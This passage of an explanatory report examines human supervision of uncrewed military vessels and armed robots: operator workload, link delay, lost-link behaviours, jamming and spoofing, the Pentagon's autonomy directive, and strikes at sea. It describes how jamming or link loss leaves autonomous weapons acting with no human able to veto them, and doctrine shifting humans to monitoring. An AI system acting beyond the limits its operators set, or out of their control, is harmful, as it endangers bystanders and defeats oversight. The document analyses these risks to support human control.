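| Time available to act | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse performance with 20 seconds |
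| Decision-support software | Available or not | Worse performance without it |

The drop in performance with three vessels is a warning for anyone planning to give one operator eight. The small effect of quiet monitoring is limited reassurance, because 30 minutes is only a fraction of a normal watch and people in an experiment expect something to happen. Five conditions with two settings each make 32 combinations, as many as there were participants, so the results are better evidence about each condition separately than about how they combine. The experiment was not designed to test how someone supervising three vessels copes with a 20-second emergency at the end of a six-hour watch, which would be useful to know.

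The gamers' result partly supports the Air Force major's claim that anyone who had played video games could learn to drive the Tyndall robots. It does not mean that navigators' training is unnecessary, because a simulated emergency lasting up to a minute barely tests the knowledge navigators use to avoid emergencies.

In an earlier simulator study, *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks*, six people used an adapted ship's bridge system to supervise uncrewed cargo ships from shore. The study found that operators could still have difficulties, including limits on what they could perceive, even when each technical component was reliable. Six people are too few to measure how common such difficulties are, but the result is a good reason to test the whole station with its operators rather than the equipment alone.

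Outside the simulator, taking over can be much slower. *Foundation models on the bridge* cites a survey about conventional merchant ships in which responding and understanding the situation again could take minutes, including the time to walk to the controls. The time available in dangerous situations varied widely but was also several minutes, so some crews would be too late. The paper therefore proposes that software choose one cautious manoeuvre, such as stopping, while it waits for a person, who can override it immediately. This gives the operator more time if stopping is safe, which it may not be in a narrow channel with a tanker behind.

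Over-trust, unlike boredom, can affect an alert operator. Someone who has seen the software handle 500 crossings correctly has good reason to expect it to handle the next one, and may stop checking. This matters most when the software misses something, because no alarm sounds and the operator has to notice the mistake unaided. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* says remote operators must be able to check the system's performance independently. For example, an operator might compare the camera view with the contact list every few minutes to look for boats missing from the list.

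Skills also fade when the software does most of the steering. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* reports, based on interviews, that this happened quickly among the crew of one highly automated vessel. Regularly steering by hand, even when the automation could easily have done the job, seemed to help. A unit can schedule such practice, though it would make the vessel's autonomy statistics look worse.

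The review also recommends that operators prove their competence in realistic scenarios instead of just completing a course. The scenarios should include faulty sensors, slow communications, several vessels at once and emergency handovers. A commander could reasonably require operators to pass while supervising as many vessels as they will on duty.

### What delay does to steering

When a person steers a USV by video, the delay in the control loop is the time it takes for the camera image to reach the control station, the person to react, and the command to travel back to the boat. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a high-orbit communications satellite and back to the ground, so an image and the command sent in response spend about half a second in transit. Compressing the video, passing the data through networks and the operator's reaction time add to the delay.

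At its top speed of 35 knots, the Corsair travels about 36 metres, almost five times its length, during a two-second control loop. If a floating log appears on the camera 30 metres ahead, the boat will have hit it before the operator's command arrives. The table shows how far a boat travels during this and longer delays.

| Speed | 2 seconds (control loop) | 20 seconds (short warning) | 60 seconds (slow takeover) |
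|---|---|---|---|
| 3 knots | 3 m | 31 m | 93 m |
| 12 knots | 12 m | 123 m | 370 m |
| 35 knots | 36 m | 360 m | 1,080 m |

None of these figures includes the distance the boat needs to turn or stop once it gets the command. The Corsair's actual delay is not public, and it presumably varies with the communications link.

Delay also makes it easy to oversteer. The operator turns the wheel, sees no change and turns it further. Two seconds later the boat begins the first turn, and then the second, so the operator steers back too hard. The usual remedy is to make a small correction and wait to see its effect, which works at 3 knots but not at 35. At high speed, it makes more sense to let software on the boat avoid obstacles while the person chooses where the boat goes. If someone must steer by hand, slowing down is the simplest way to reduce the distance the boat travels during the delay.

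### The rescue of the Apache crew

On the night of 8–9 June 2026, an American AH-64 Apache attack helicopter went down off Oman, near the Strait of Hormuz, with two soldiers aboard. President Trump said Iran had shot it down. CBS News' *U.S. Apache helicopter shot down by Iran, Trump says* cites two sources who said an armed Iranian drone had hit it, though the military was still investigating the cause.

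Accounts differ on when the helicopter crashed and when its crew was rescued. U.S. Central Command's *U.S. Army Crew Safely Rescued After Helicopter Lost at Sea* (2026) puts the rescue at 7:33 p.m. Eastern time, or 3:33 a.m. in Oman. *Unmanned drone boat rescues 2 US crew members after helicopter downed* (Martinez, 2026) gives that same minute for the crash, while MarineLink's *US Navy Drone Rescues Apache Helicopter Crew* (2026) puts the crash at about 3 a.m. local time. In all three, the rescue took roughly two hours. The timing matters for judging the boat's cameras because it determines whether the boat picked up the soldiers in darkness or at around sunrise.

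Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Air Force and the Army's 82nd Airborne Division helped with the search and a Navy drone boat picked up the crew. The boat was one of Task Force 59's Corsairs, which had been in the region since late March. Captain Tim Hawkins, a Central Command spokesman, said commanders chose it because it was close and capable. He told The Wall Street Journal that the force had practised such a rescue in exercises, "but not quite necessarily like this", according to TWZ's *This Is The Corsair Drone Boat That Plucked The Downed Apache Crew*.

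An official told Martinez that the boat located the two soldiers and that they boarded it. It carried them to another spot on the water, where a helicopter hoisted them up. Both were in stable condition. This was apparently the first time the US military had rescued anyone at sea with an uncrewed vessel.

The soldiers' ability to climb aboard was important because an unconscious person in the water would have needed someone to lift them out. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, said these boats were not necessarily equipped for search and rescue. Stars and Stripes (2026) notes that robots are of limited use for severe injuries without medics.

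Much of the coverage emphasised the boat's autonomy. DefenseScoop (2026) wrote that the US military had never before publicised a wartime case of an autonomous vessel finding and picking up aircrew. The OECD's *AI-Enabled Drone Boat Rescues Downed US Pilots Near Oman* (2026), an AI-generated summary on a monitoring site, went further, stating that the drone "autonomously located and rescued" the pilots. But AFP's *Drone rescue highlights US Navy's autonomous push* reported that military officials had told US media about "an operator piloting from afar". SlashGear also wrote that human operators had to guide the boat.

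AFP's version is more convincing because it describes how people controlled the boat that night, whereas "autonomous surface vessel" is the manufacturer's name for the type. But AFP's account is second-hand, from officials it does not name. Both descriptions could be partly true. According to gCaptain, the Corsair can work under remote supervision or autonomously, so software may have handled the fast run to the area before a person took over near the soldiers. Nobody has said publicly when the operator began steering, where they were, or whether they were a sailor or a contractor.

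If AFP's report is correct, a person took control for a task unlike the boat's usual missions, with two people in the water whom its hull or propulsion could have injured. This is probably typical, with software handling long, routine passages and the operator taking over when the task is unfamiliar or a small mistake could injure someone. At 3 knots, the boat travels about 3 metres during a two-second delay, which is far enough to hit a nearby swimmer.

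Operators also need to perform at their best at short notice, possibly after hours of watching a boat patrol. An operator steering a rescue cannot safely supervise anything else, so a fan-out of six drops to one until the rescue ends. A station that gives each operator several boats therefore needs a second person ready to take over the others immediately.

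## Deciding what the machine does when contact is lost

Once a machine loses contact, nobody can correct it, and the only human limits on it are those set beforehand. Engineers call its programmed response lost-link behaviour.

### Why links fail

Distance is the simplest cause of lost contact. Most short-range radio links need a nearly straight path, so the curve of the Earth eventually blocks them. The maximum range in nautical miles is roughly 2.2 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. So a boat with its antenna at 2 metres can reach a ship with its antenna at 25 metres from about 14 nautical miles away. Beyond that it needs a satellite, an aircraft or another vessel to relay the signal. Thick walls and hills can cut off a four-legged robot at much shorter range, and heavy rain weakens some satellite signals.

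Satellite networks fail too. In August 2025 a global Starlink outage left two dozen US Navy USVs drifting off California for almost an hour, according to Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026). In April 2025, Starlink had trouble carrying the data needed to control several boats and flying drones at once, so a link that works for one boat may fail when one operator controls a fleet. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute thinks Starlink's low cost and wide coverage outweigh the risk of an outage. His view is reasonable if the vessels can operate safely for an hour without contact.

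An enemy can jam a link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. It can also spoof the vessel by sending false signals, often imitating GPS, so that the vessel miscalculates its position. Operators may also switch off a vessel's radio because transmissions can reveal where it is. When a vessel goes silent unexpectedly, operators at the control station may be unable to tell at first whether the cause is a network fault, jamming or a sinking.

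### Choosing a lost-link behaviour

The software first needs a rule for deciding that contact is lost. Typically the control station sends a regular signal, and the machine starts a timer when the signal stops arriving. With a five-second timer, a USV may turn for home whenever a wave blocks its antenna. With a 30-minute timer, a vessel at 12 knots will travel six nautical miles before it reacts. A staged response avoids both problems. For example, the vessel could try other links at once, slow down after one minute and start for home after ten.

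The table compares the main choices. In it, stopping a vessel means cutting propulsion and letting it drift, while holding position means using the engine to stay near one point. For a quadruped, stopping means sitting down with the motors off, and holding position means standing still.

| Choice | Open sea | Shipping lane | Inside a building | Near an enemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to another link | Restores control with little disruption | Restores control, but the vessel must keep avoiding traffic meanwhile | A relay or cable may work where direct radio fails | May defeat jamming, but new transmissions can reveal the vessel |
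| Stop | Saves fuel, though the vessel drifts | Prevents a wrong turn, but a ship behind may hit it | Keeps the robot from walking into people | Looks less threatening, but makes capture easy |
| Hold position | Makes the vessel easy to find | Suitable only outside the lane | Keeps cameras steady, but drains the battery | Keeps watch, but makes the vessel predictable |
| Return | Brings the vessel back if it has enough fuel | Clears the lane, but may mean crossing traffic | Takes the robot back to where the link worked | Moves it away, but may lead the enemy to its base |
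| Continue the mission | Suits a long passage or survey | Keeps the vessel's movements predictable to others | Suits mapping an empty building | Completes an urgent task, but may look like an attack |
| Disable itself | Makes sense only if the vessel is a danger | Leaves an obstacle in the lane | Stops a dangerous robot, which may collapse on someone | Can protect data and equipment from capture |

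Stopping when contact is lost can cause an accident, even though it seems cautious. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) points out that the driver behind a remotely driven car cannot anticipate sudden braking caused by a lost connection, and may hit the car. Ships usually leave larger gaps, but if the 305-metre ship in the traffic simulations described earlier could not steer around a stopped vessel, it would need about 1.5 kilometres to stop from 12 knots.

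A stationary USV is also a hazard to other USVs. During a July 2025 Navy test off California, one drone boat stalled because of a software fault, and another hit it and vaulted over its deck, according to BNN Bloomberg's *The U.S. Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025). A vessel with working collision avoidance should usually leave a shipping lane before it stops.

Acting after contact is lost requires some autonomy, even on a boat that a person normally steers by hand. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes a standard for remote driving that likewise requires a vehicle to be able to manoeuvre safely by itself when the link degrades or fails. *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations* (2025) warns that systems which only halt, wait or follow a fixed protocol may stay passive just when a quick decision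 is needed.

Inside a building, it is often better for the robot to retrace a few steps than to stop, because it has already crossed that ground and had a working link there. But on a staircase with people behind it, standing still is probably safer. There is little public information about which behaviours armies choose for their quadrupeds.

Under the IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, a merchant ship is in a degraded state if a system has a problem but the ship can still operate within its operational envelope, the limits within which it is safe. If it cannot stay within those limits, it enters a fallback state. A ship that switches from satellite to radio might only be degraded, while one that has lost every link it needs would enter a fallback state. The response must be predefined and testable, and should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure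 and the sea. The Code is voluntary and excludes warships, but a navy could use the same distinction.

### Finding the way without GPS

An enemy who jams the control link may jam GPS as well. A vessel that does not know its position cannot reliably return to port or stay out of a forbidden area.

An inertial navigation system starts from a known position and uses motion sensors to track every turn and change of speed. It needs no outside signal, but small errors accumulate. If the error grows by half a nautical mile an hour, a vessel that planned to pass 4 miles from a forbidden area could be inside it after eight hours. The safety margin should grow with time unless the vessel can correct its position estimate, for example by matching a radar picture of the coast to a chart. NIWC Pacific, a US Navy laboratory, is working on more precise fibre-optic gyroscopes, the sensors that measure rotation.

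The backup links and GPS-free navigation that Leidos claims for Seahawk would help with both problems. In its account in *Sea Hunter and Seahawk Hit Milestones at RIMPAC* (Ocean News & Technology), Leidos does not say how long the ship went without GPS, how far it strayed, or whether testers jammed the signal or switched off the receiver. It also does not explain what Seahawk does if all its links fail.

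A backup link needs a working control station at the other end. If the warship controlling a USV sinks, another station must have the access codes and the authority to take over. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raises this problem and reports a warning from Admiral Daryl Caudle, the US Navy's top officer, that what has worked on land in Ukraine would be much harder across 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific.

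### The eight-boat Corsair trial

In January 2026 Saronic operated eight Corsairs for about a week, more than 70 nautical miles offshore. People directed them from a centre on land and from support craft at sea. The fleet covered more than 4,500 nautical miles, and one boat stayed in position for five days, starting its engine only when necessary.

Saronic says in Marine Link's *Saronic Completes Multi-Day Corsair Deployment with 24/7 Operations* (2026) that its boats navigated safely even in "comms-disabled environments". According to WorkBoat, Saronic intentionally limited the links. The difference matters because a limited link might still carry a command to stop. Saronic also simulated a loss of communications during several day and night interceptions. It says that boats in such conditions must rely on internal navigation and on passive sensors, which don't send out signals.

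The trial is evidence that a Corsair can keep working without constant instructions, but weaker evidence that it will make the right choice when no one can step in. Saronic ran and paid for the exercise, had support craft at sea, and did not report how long the silent periods lasted or how often people intervened. It also did not say whether the boats chose what to intercept or pursued a target someone had assigned.

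### Why jamming encourages autonomy

Jamming in the Black Sea has pushed Ukrainian developers towards more onboard autonomy. A remotely controlled attack boat that loses contact during its final approach may miss. Developers can add more communication links, then software that keeps the boat on course, and finally software that recognises the target and steers into it. Each addition makes jamming less effective but gives the operator less control over the last few minutes. In August 2025, however, Ukraine's sea drones were still mainly remote-controlled, according to BNN Bloomberg.

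American companies advertise autonomy for the same reason. NextGen Defense reports that Leidos and Havoc are developing software that should let air, surface and underwater craft act as a team when communications are degraded or denied. Their first test platform is a USV called Sea Archer.

A law that requires a vessel to stop whenever it loses contact lets an enemy with a jammer stop it at will. Allowing the vessel to carry on avoids this, but it may then act when nobody can veto the action. Setting limits in advance makes carrying on safer, but still leaves nobody able to veto an action while contact is lost.

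### Setting limits in advance

A mission order can restrict where a machine goes, how long it works alone, how fast it moves and what it may do. According to Janes, a Corsair operator can choose an economy or cruise speed and draw the boundary of a search area on a screen. Keep-out zones mark places inside the permitted area that the vessel must avoid, such as a fishing ground or another country's waters.

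These limits also make a lost vessel easier to find. After six hours at 12 knots, an unrestricted vessel could be anywhere within 72 nautical miles, an area of about 16,000 square miles. If it must stay inside a 10-by-10-mile box, searchers need to cover only 100 square miles. This assumes its navigation still works, since a vessel receiving spoofed position signals may leave the box without detecting the error.

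Time limits need an instruction for what the vessel does when they expire. "Stop after two hours" is dangerous if the vessel could be in a shipping lane by then. A lower speed limit reduces the damage from a collision, but the vessel then takes longer to leave a dangerous area.

The list of permitted tasks should be specific. An instruction to "continue surveillance" might allow a vessel to follow a warship for hours, so a better one would be "photograph vessels from at least five miles away, and do not follow them." The US Department of Defense's 2012 rules barred semi-autonomous weapons aboard uncrewed platforms, when communications failed, from attacking targets that a person had not already selected.

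Limits can conflict. The shortest way home may cross a keep-out zone, or a vessel may have to enter one to avoid a collision. Someone should rank the limits before departure and test how the software handles such conflicts.

### Whether approval before departure is human control

The best argument for counting advance approval as control is that armed forces already rely on it. A submarine captain may spend weeks out of contact while following orders from ashore. A commander who has studied the chart, forecast and likely traffic may also make a better decision before departure than an operator who has 20 seconds to respond to an alarm. According to Military Times' *CENTCOM has become a battle lab for unmanned systems* (2026), the US Navy's February 2026 Fighting Instructions provide for "Delegated Autonomy Levels", which define what crewed and uncrewed units may do independently. The level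 depends partly on how well a unit can sense its surroundings, work out what matters and act without waiting for headquarters. Horowitz argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that Pentagon policy does not require a human in the loop for weapons.

The strongest objection is that a submarine has a captain aboard who can notice when the reasons for an order no longer apply. Software can respond to a change only as well as its design and training allow. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the Pentagon's directive lists degraded communications, jamming and spoofing among the possible causes of failure in autonomous weapons. The same interference may therefore cut the machine off from its supervisor and make it break the limits the supervisor set.

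*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) gives a hypothetical example at sea. A remote operator sees that a crewless ship is about to hit another vessel, but loses contact before sending a command. The ship switches to autonomous operation, fails to follow the COLREGs and kills several of the other vessel's crew. In the example, salt has also built up on the ship's cameras, which its owners could have foreseen. The person who approved the voyage may have set sensible limits, but could not keep the ship within them when its cameras were dirty.

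Advance approval is better seen as control over the limits than over each decision made within them. That control is quite strong on a six-hour passage through empty ocean, where little is likely to change, but in a busy strait the approval may be out of date within minutes. An auditor should therefore record what the commander approved, when contact failed and which decisions the software made afterwards.

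### A patrol vessel near a rival's warship

Suppose an unarmed USV on surveillance is travelling at 12 knots when it loses contact 20 nautical miles from a rival's warship. Traffic is light, and nobody knows whether the cause is jamming or a fault. The warship can travel at 30 knots. The last column shows how soon the warship could reach the USV if it set off immediately.

| Option | Main risk | Earliest arrival |
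|---|---|---|
| Switch to another link | Jamming blocks every link, or the new transmission reveals the USV's position | 29 to 67 minutes, depending on course |
| Stop | The USV drifts and looks abandoned | About 40 minutes |
| Hold position | The warship's crew can easily find and seize it | 40 minutes |
| Return, directly away from the warship | False GPS signals send the USV the wrong way | 67 minutes |
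| Continue, directly towards the warship | The warship's crew mistakes the approach for an attack | 29 minutes |
| Disable itself | A brief outage costs the owner a vessel and leaves a hazard at sea | 40 minutes |

The best plan is probably for the USV to try its other links while turning away at a steady speed. This loses little surveillance time if the outage lasts only a few minutes, and in a longer outage it gains time and is less likely to alarm the warship's crew. The USV should keep avoiding traffic and use inertial navigation to check for false GPS signals. After reaching a preset point farther away, it could hold position for a fixed period and then go home, if it has enough fuel left.

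An adversary can still seize a USV, as Iranian forces briefly did with American ones in 2022. Erasing sensitive data and access codes when someone boards is usually better than sinking the vessel, because a false alarm then does less damage. Operators should still test that function before departure, since a wave or a curious fisherman could trigger it.

Operators ashore should follow the same plan on a chart. After an hour, they would expect the USV to be about 12 miles from where they lost contact, and could send a friendly ship or aircraft there. They could also warn nearby ships that an uncrewed vessel is out of contact, although the rival's crew would probably hear the warning too.

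## Keeping a human decision over the use of weapons

A USV that loses contact may hit another ship or be seized by a rival. If it is armed, it may also attack the wrong target, so its supervisor needs to know which parts of an attack a person controls, and for how long.

### The steps of an attack

An attack has five steps, and a person can take part in each. The table uses the example of a USV hunting an enemy missile boat.

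| Step | What software can do | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Pick out a contact on radar or camera | Choose the area to search and watch the feed |
| Identify | Label the contact "missile boat" | Compare the label with the picture and with reports from elsewhere |
| Decide | Recommend an attack, or choose the target outright | Choose the target, or approve or reject the recommendation |
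| Release | Time the shot and fire | Pull the trigger or send the command to fire |
| Stop | Break off if the target changes or disappears | Watch the target and call off the attack |

Weapons are often released seconds after the decision to attack a target, but the gap can be days. A commander might choose a pier from satellite photographs on Monday and send an explosive boat against it on Wednesday. If a passenger ferry has tied up there in the meantime, only someone watching the pier on Wednesday can correct the decision.

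Whether anyone can stop an attack depends on the weapon. Nobody can recall a bullet or a grenade, but an operator can turn a one-way attack vessel away until the last few seconds if its link works. At the Corsair's top speed of 35 knots, an operator who notices dockworkers when the boat is 500 metres from the pier has about 28 seconds to turn it, minus the delay in the link.

### Steering, aiming and firing

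Autonomous steering takes a machine where someone has sent it. Targeting aids help find, identify and aim at targets. With autonomous weapon release, software starts the attack without a person choosing the target or giving the order.

A vessel's success at steering itself is poor evidence that it can identify targets, because software can often avoid a boat without knowing what kind it is. Targeting software has to tell a fishing boat from a missile boat, perhaps in bad light and when the crew has disguised one as the other.

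A targeting aid can also take over part of the decision without anyone meaning it to. If radar shows twenty contacts and the software passes on only the one it rates as hostile, the operator still fires the weapon but cannot reconsider the nineteen contacts the software has already ruled out.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version.

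The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It still counts as autonomous if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous system is intended to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

Software on a semi-autonomous weapon can therefore perform most of the functions in the table above. It may find, track, identify and rank targets, determine when to fire and guide the weapon in, as long as an operator decides which targets to attack. The operator may select a group of targets, but it must be a specific group, such as a single flotilla. "Every missile boat of this class" is a type of target, so a weapon that searches for and attacks targets on that instruction is autonomous.

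The next table applies these definitions to some imaginary machines. The classifications are a reading of the text and not Pentagon rulings.

| Machine | Class under the 2023 text | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Robot dog that aims and fires at a target its operator selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Explosive boat that steers itself to a pier a commander chose | Semi-autonomous | No |
| USV that attacks any missile boat of one class inside a set area | Autonomous | Yes |
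| Gun that defends a USV against drones while an operator watches | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| The same gun, sent to shoot down drones over an enemy port | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| Unarmed patrol robot | Outside the directive | No |

An explosive boat that someone steers by hand all the way is harder to classify under the directive. It is arguably both a manually guided munition, which the directive excludes, and a remotely operated armed platform, which the directive covers.

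Senior review requires three officials to approve a weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them before fielding. Among other things, they check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. If the military need is urgent, any of the four can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review.

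The exemption for defensive weapons lets navies put an automatic gun on a USV without senior review, if the gun is for defending the vessel against "materiel" targets. An operator must supervise the gun and be able to end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. An incoming drone clearly counts as materiel, but it is less clear whether a speedboat with three people in it does, because the directive leaves the definition to a separate military dictionary. If the link to the operator drops, nobody can end an engagement, but the gun is still classified as supervised.

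Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt only if they have no mode intended for autonomous operation, so the exemption also depends on what "intended" means. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, forces field some weapons as semi-autonomous through doctrine and policy alone, although the weapons can operate fully autonomously. On such a weapon, a standing order or a menu setting may be all that preserves the operator's decision. An auditor should therefore ask which modes the software contains, as well as which ones the unit uses.

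The directive binds only the Defense Department. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has been active in using armed drones abroad.

### What counts as appropriate judgment

The directive requires a weapon's design to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define that phrase. The Arms Control Association noted that the 2023 revision again left it undefined, and Human Rights Watch called this a missed opportunity to clear up an ambiguity from 2012. The think tank CNAS (2023) observed that the wording had not changed and was central to the American position at the United Nations.

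There is a reasonable case for leaving the phrase loose, although an auditor cannot easily show that a programme has failed such a vague standard. A gun with four seconds to stop a missile cannot involve a person as much as a robot dog in a street can, so one fixed standard would be too strict for the gun or too lax for the robot dog.

Other parts of the directive are easier to check. The control screen must clearly show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will, and the armed services must certify that operators have had the necessary training. An auditor can sit beside an operator and ask which actions they must perform and how they would switch the weapon off.

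Pentagon AI projects do not always follow the department's guidance. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, published a survey of officials from ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. Still, the directive requires a monitoring regime before an autonomous weapon that needs senior review enters service. The office that helps teach staff about the principles had filled only three of its ten posts.

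### If contact fails during an attack

When the Department of Defense rewrote the directive in 2023, it left out a 2012 rule on semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. Under that rule, if contact failed, the weapon could attack only targets a person had already selected.

If an operator selects a missile boat as the target and the USV then loses contact with the operator, the USV may finish the attack under both the 2012 rule and the 2023 text. The 2012 rule required a semi-autonomous weapon to be designed so that it could not choose a target itself if it lost contact while still searching. Under the 2023 text, a weapon intended to choose its own target in those circumstances is an autonomous weapon, which the Pentagon can approve.

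The 2023 directive does set a more general limit. A weapon must complete its engagement within a time and an area that fit the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator. A weapon without a communications link cannot get that input, so it must end the engagement. This protects people only if someone has set a sensible time and area.

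Under the directive's definition of failure, designers have to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the aims of the mission. The directive therefore does not require holding fire whenever there is doubt.

### Whether the directive changed in 2025 or 2026

The 2023 text was still the governing policy in June 2026. On 5 June, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the defense secretary to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also reported a deadline of early September.

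There is no public sign that the Pentagon met it. The 2023 text is the latest version available, though the department may have issued unreleased guidance. An officer can check the Pentagon's directives website for the current rules.

Some members of Congress worry that a quick revision of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy could remove safeguards. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how he would reduce the risks if the new policy sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Gallego was concerned about unintended harm to Americans and their allies. A Senate panel has since approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.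 Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, but its approval does not make them law.

Other Pentagon documents already point towards a smaller human role. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes targeting doctrine that the military revised in April 2026 and has not published. A new chapter envisions moving from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move the person from in the loop to on the loop. The doctrine says that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, but also that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas.

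A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The official's statement and the chapter can both be accurate, since the official was describing present practice and the chapter is about the future. A supervisor should not treat that statement as a promise about the next version of the directive.

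The department is also planning a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command. A memo of 3 December set a target date of October 2027, but support in Congress looks doubtful, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

### Meaningful human control and the talks in Geneva

Many governments and campaigners use a different standard, "meaningful human control". The campaign described in Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) seeks to prohibit weapons that select and engage targets without such control.

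The American phrase concerns whether the design leaves room for judgment, which a commander may exercise hours before the attack. "Control" suggests that someone can still affect the outcome. Pentagon officials could approve a USV that attacks any missile boat of one class inside a set area if they thought the limits on area and time were tight enough. Supporters of meaningful human control would probably insist that a person approve each target. There is no agreed measure of "meaningful" either, so a government could endorse the phrase and still argue that setting the area was enough control.

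Governments discuss these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. The members decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. At the review conference in December 2021, most countries wanted to negotiate binding rules, but Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch. The conference agreed only to ten more days of discussion in 2022. An American proposal for a voluntary code of conduct won little support.

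The review conference of November 2026 ended similarly. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. It did not commit to making the accord binding.

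Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement but accepted that others might focus on its shortcomings. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The campaigners have the better case, because the UN secretary-general had wanted negotiations to start in 2026 and the conference did not start them.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as governments did when they banned antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions. No single country could then veto it. But a treaty binds only the countries that join, and those developing most of these weapons might not. For now, officers have to follow national rules and the general law of war.

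### Who decided in attacks and tests at sea

In 2021 the Pentagon released a short video of Ranger, one of the Ghost Fleet Overlord ships, launching an SM-6 missile. The video is evidence that a ship designed to sail without a crew can fire a large missile, but it does not show who gave the order or from where.

Digital Talon, a 2023 exercise in the Middle East, is better documented. Crewed ships and uncrewed vessels worked together to identify and target a boat standing in for a hostile force. A T38 Devil Ray then fired small missiles at the boat and hit it directly each time. A human operator at Task Force 59's operations centre ashore made the engagement decisions, according to *Exercise Digital Talon Advances Unmanned Lethality at Sea* by NAVCENT, the US naval command for the region.

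The Devil Ray therefore did not choose its own target. NAVCENT does not describe what the operator could see, how long each decision took or whether the operator could have diverted a missile in flight. The organisers also knew which boat was the target, so the exercise did not test whether the operator could tell a hostile boat from a fishing boat.

Central Command released much less about the strike on Bandar Abbas. On 12 July 2026 three Corsairs hit a submarine and ship maintenance facility at the Iranian naval base, in what Military Times reports was the first American use of sea drones in combat. The video shows an attack on a pier with a gantry that seemed to be carrying a miniature submarine, according to The Maritime Executive. It ends without any assessment of the damage. Central Command did not disclose:

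- who chose the target, and when;
- whether people steered the boats or software followed waypoints;
- whether anyone watched the final approach and could have turned the boats away;
- what the boats would have done if contact had failed.

A person probably chose the target, because a pier does not move. Planners could have picked it from photographs and given the boats its position, so software would not have needed to recognise it. Each boat would then be semi-autonomous under the directive, even if it steered itself all the way. The missing information about the final approach matters because fixed coordinates would not show whether people had walked onto the pier since the photographs were taken.

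Because the attack took place in daylight, The Maritime Executive infers that American forces faced little opposition around the base and that the base was a suitable place to test a new weapon. If so, the strike is weak evidence of how well an operator could control a Corsair under heavy jamming.

Ukraine's attack boats have a much longer combat record. According to gCaptain (2026), they have hit Russian warships many times and destroyed some, and much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet has moved out of Crimea as a result. When a boat is steered remotely, one person can recognise a ship on video, choose it as the target, and either drive the boat into it or turn away. This gives the operator close control until the video feed is lost, which jamming can cause.

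### CODiAQ and the person with the controller

CODiAQ, the armed version of the Vision 60 quadruped, is the clearest American case on land. In its launch announcement, Skyborne Technologies (2025) says operators can learn to use the robot and its handheld controller in a few days. The weapon modules, a 40 mm launcher called HAVOC and a 12-gauge weapon called CHAOS, work with the robot's target-recognition software.

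The current contract, worth $6.5 million, covers 14 robots and 28 weapon modules. In May 2026 Skyborne Technologies announced that the Pentagon had given CODiAQ a limited safety release, which allows operational testing and combat evaluations. Army testers had checked CODiAQ independently at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. The company says the testers validated key safety requirements, but it gives no results for how well the software distinguishes an armed person from an unarmed one.

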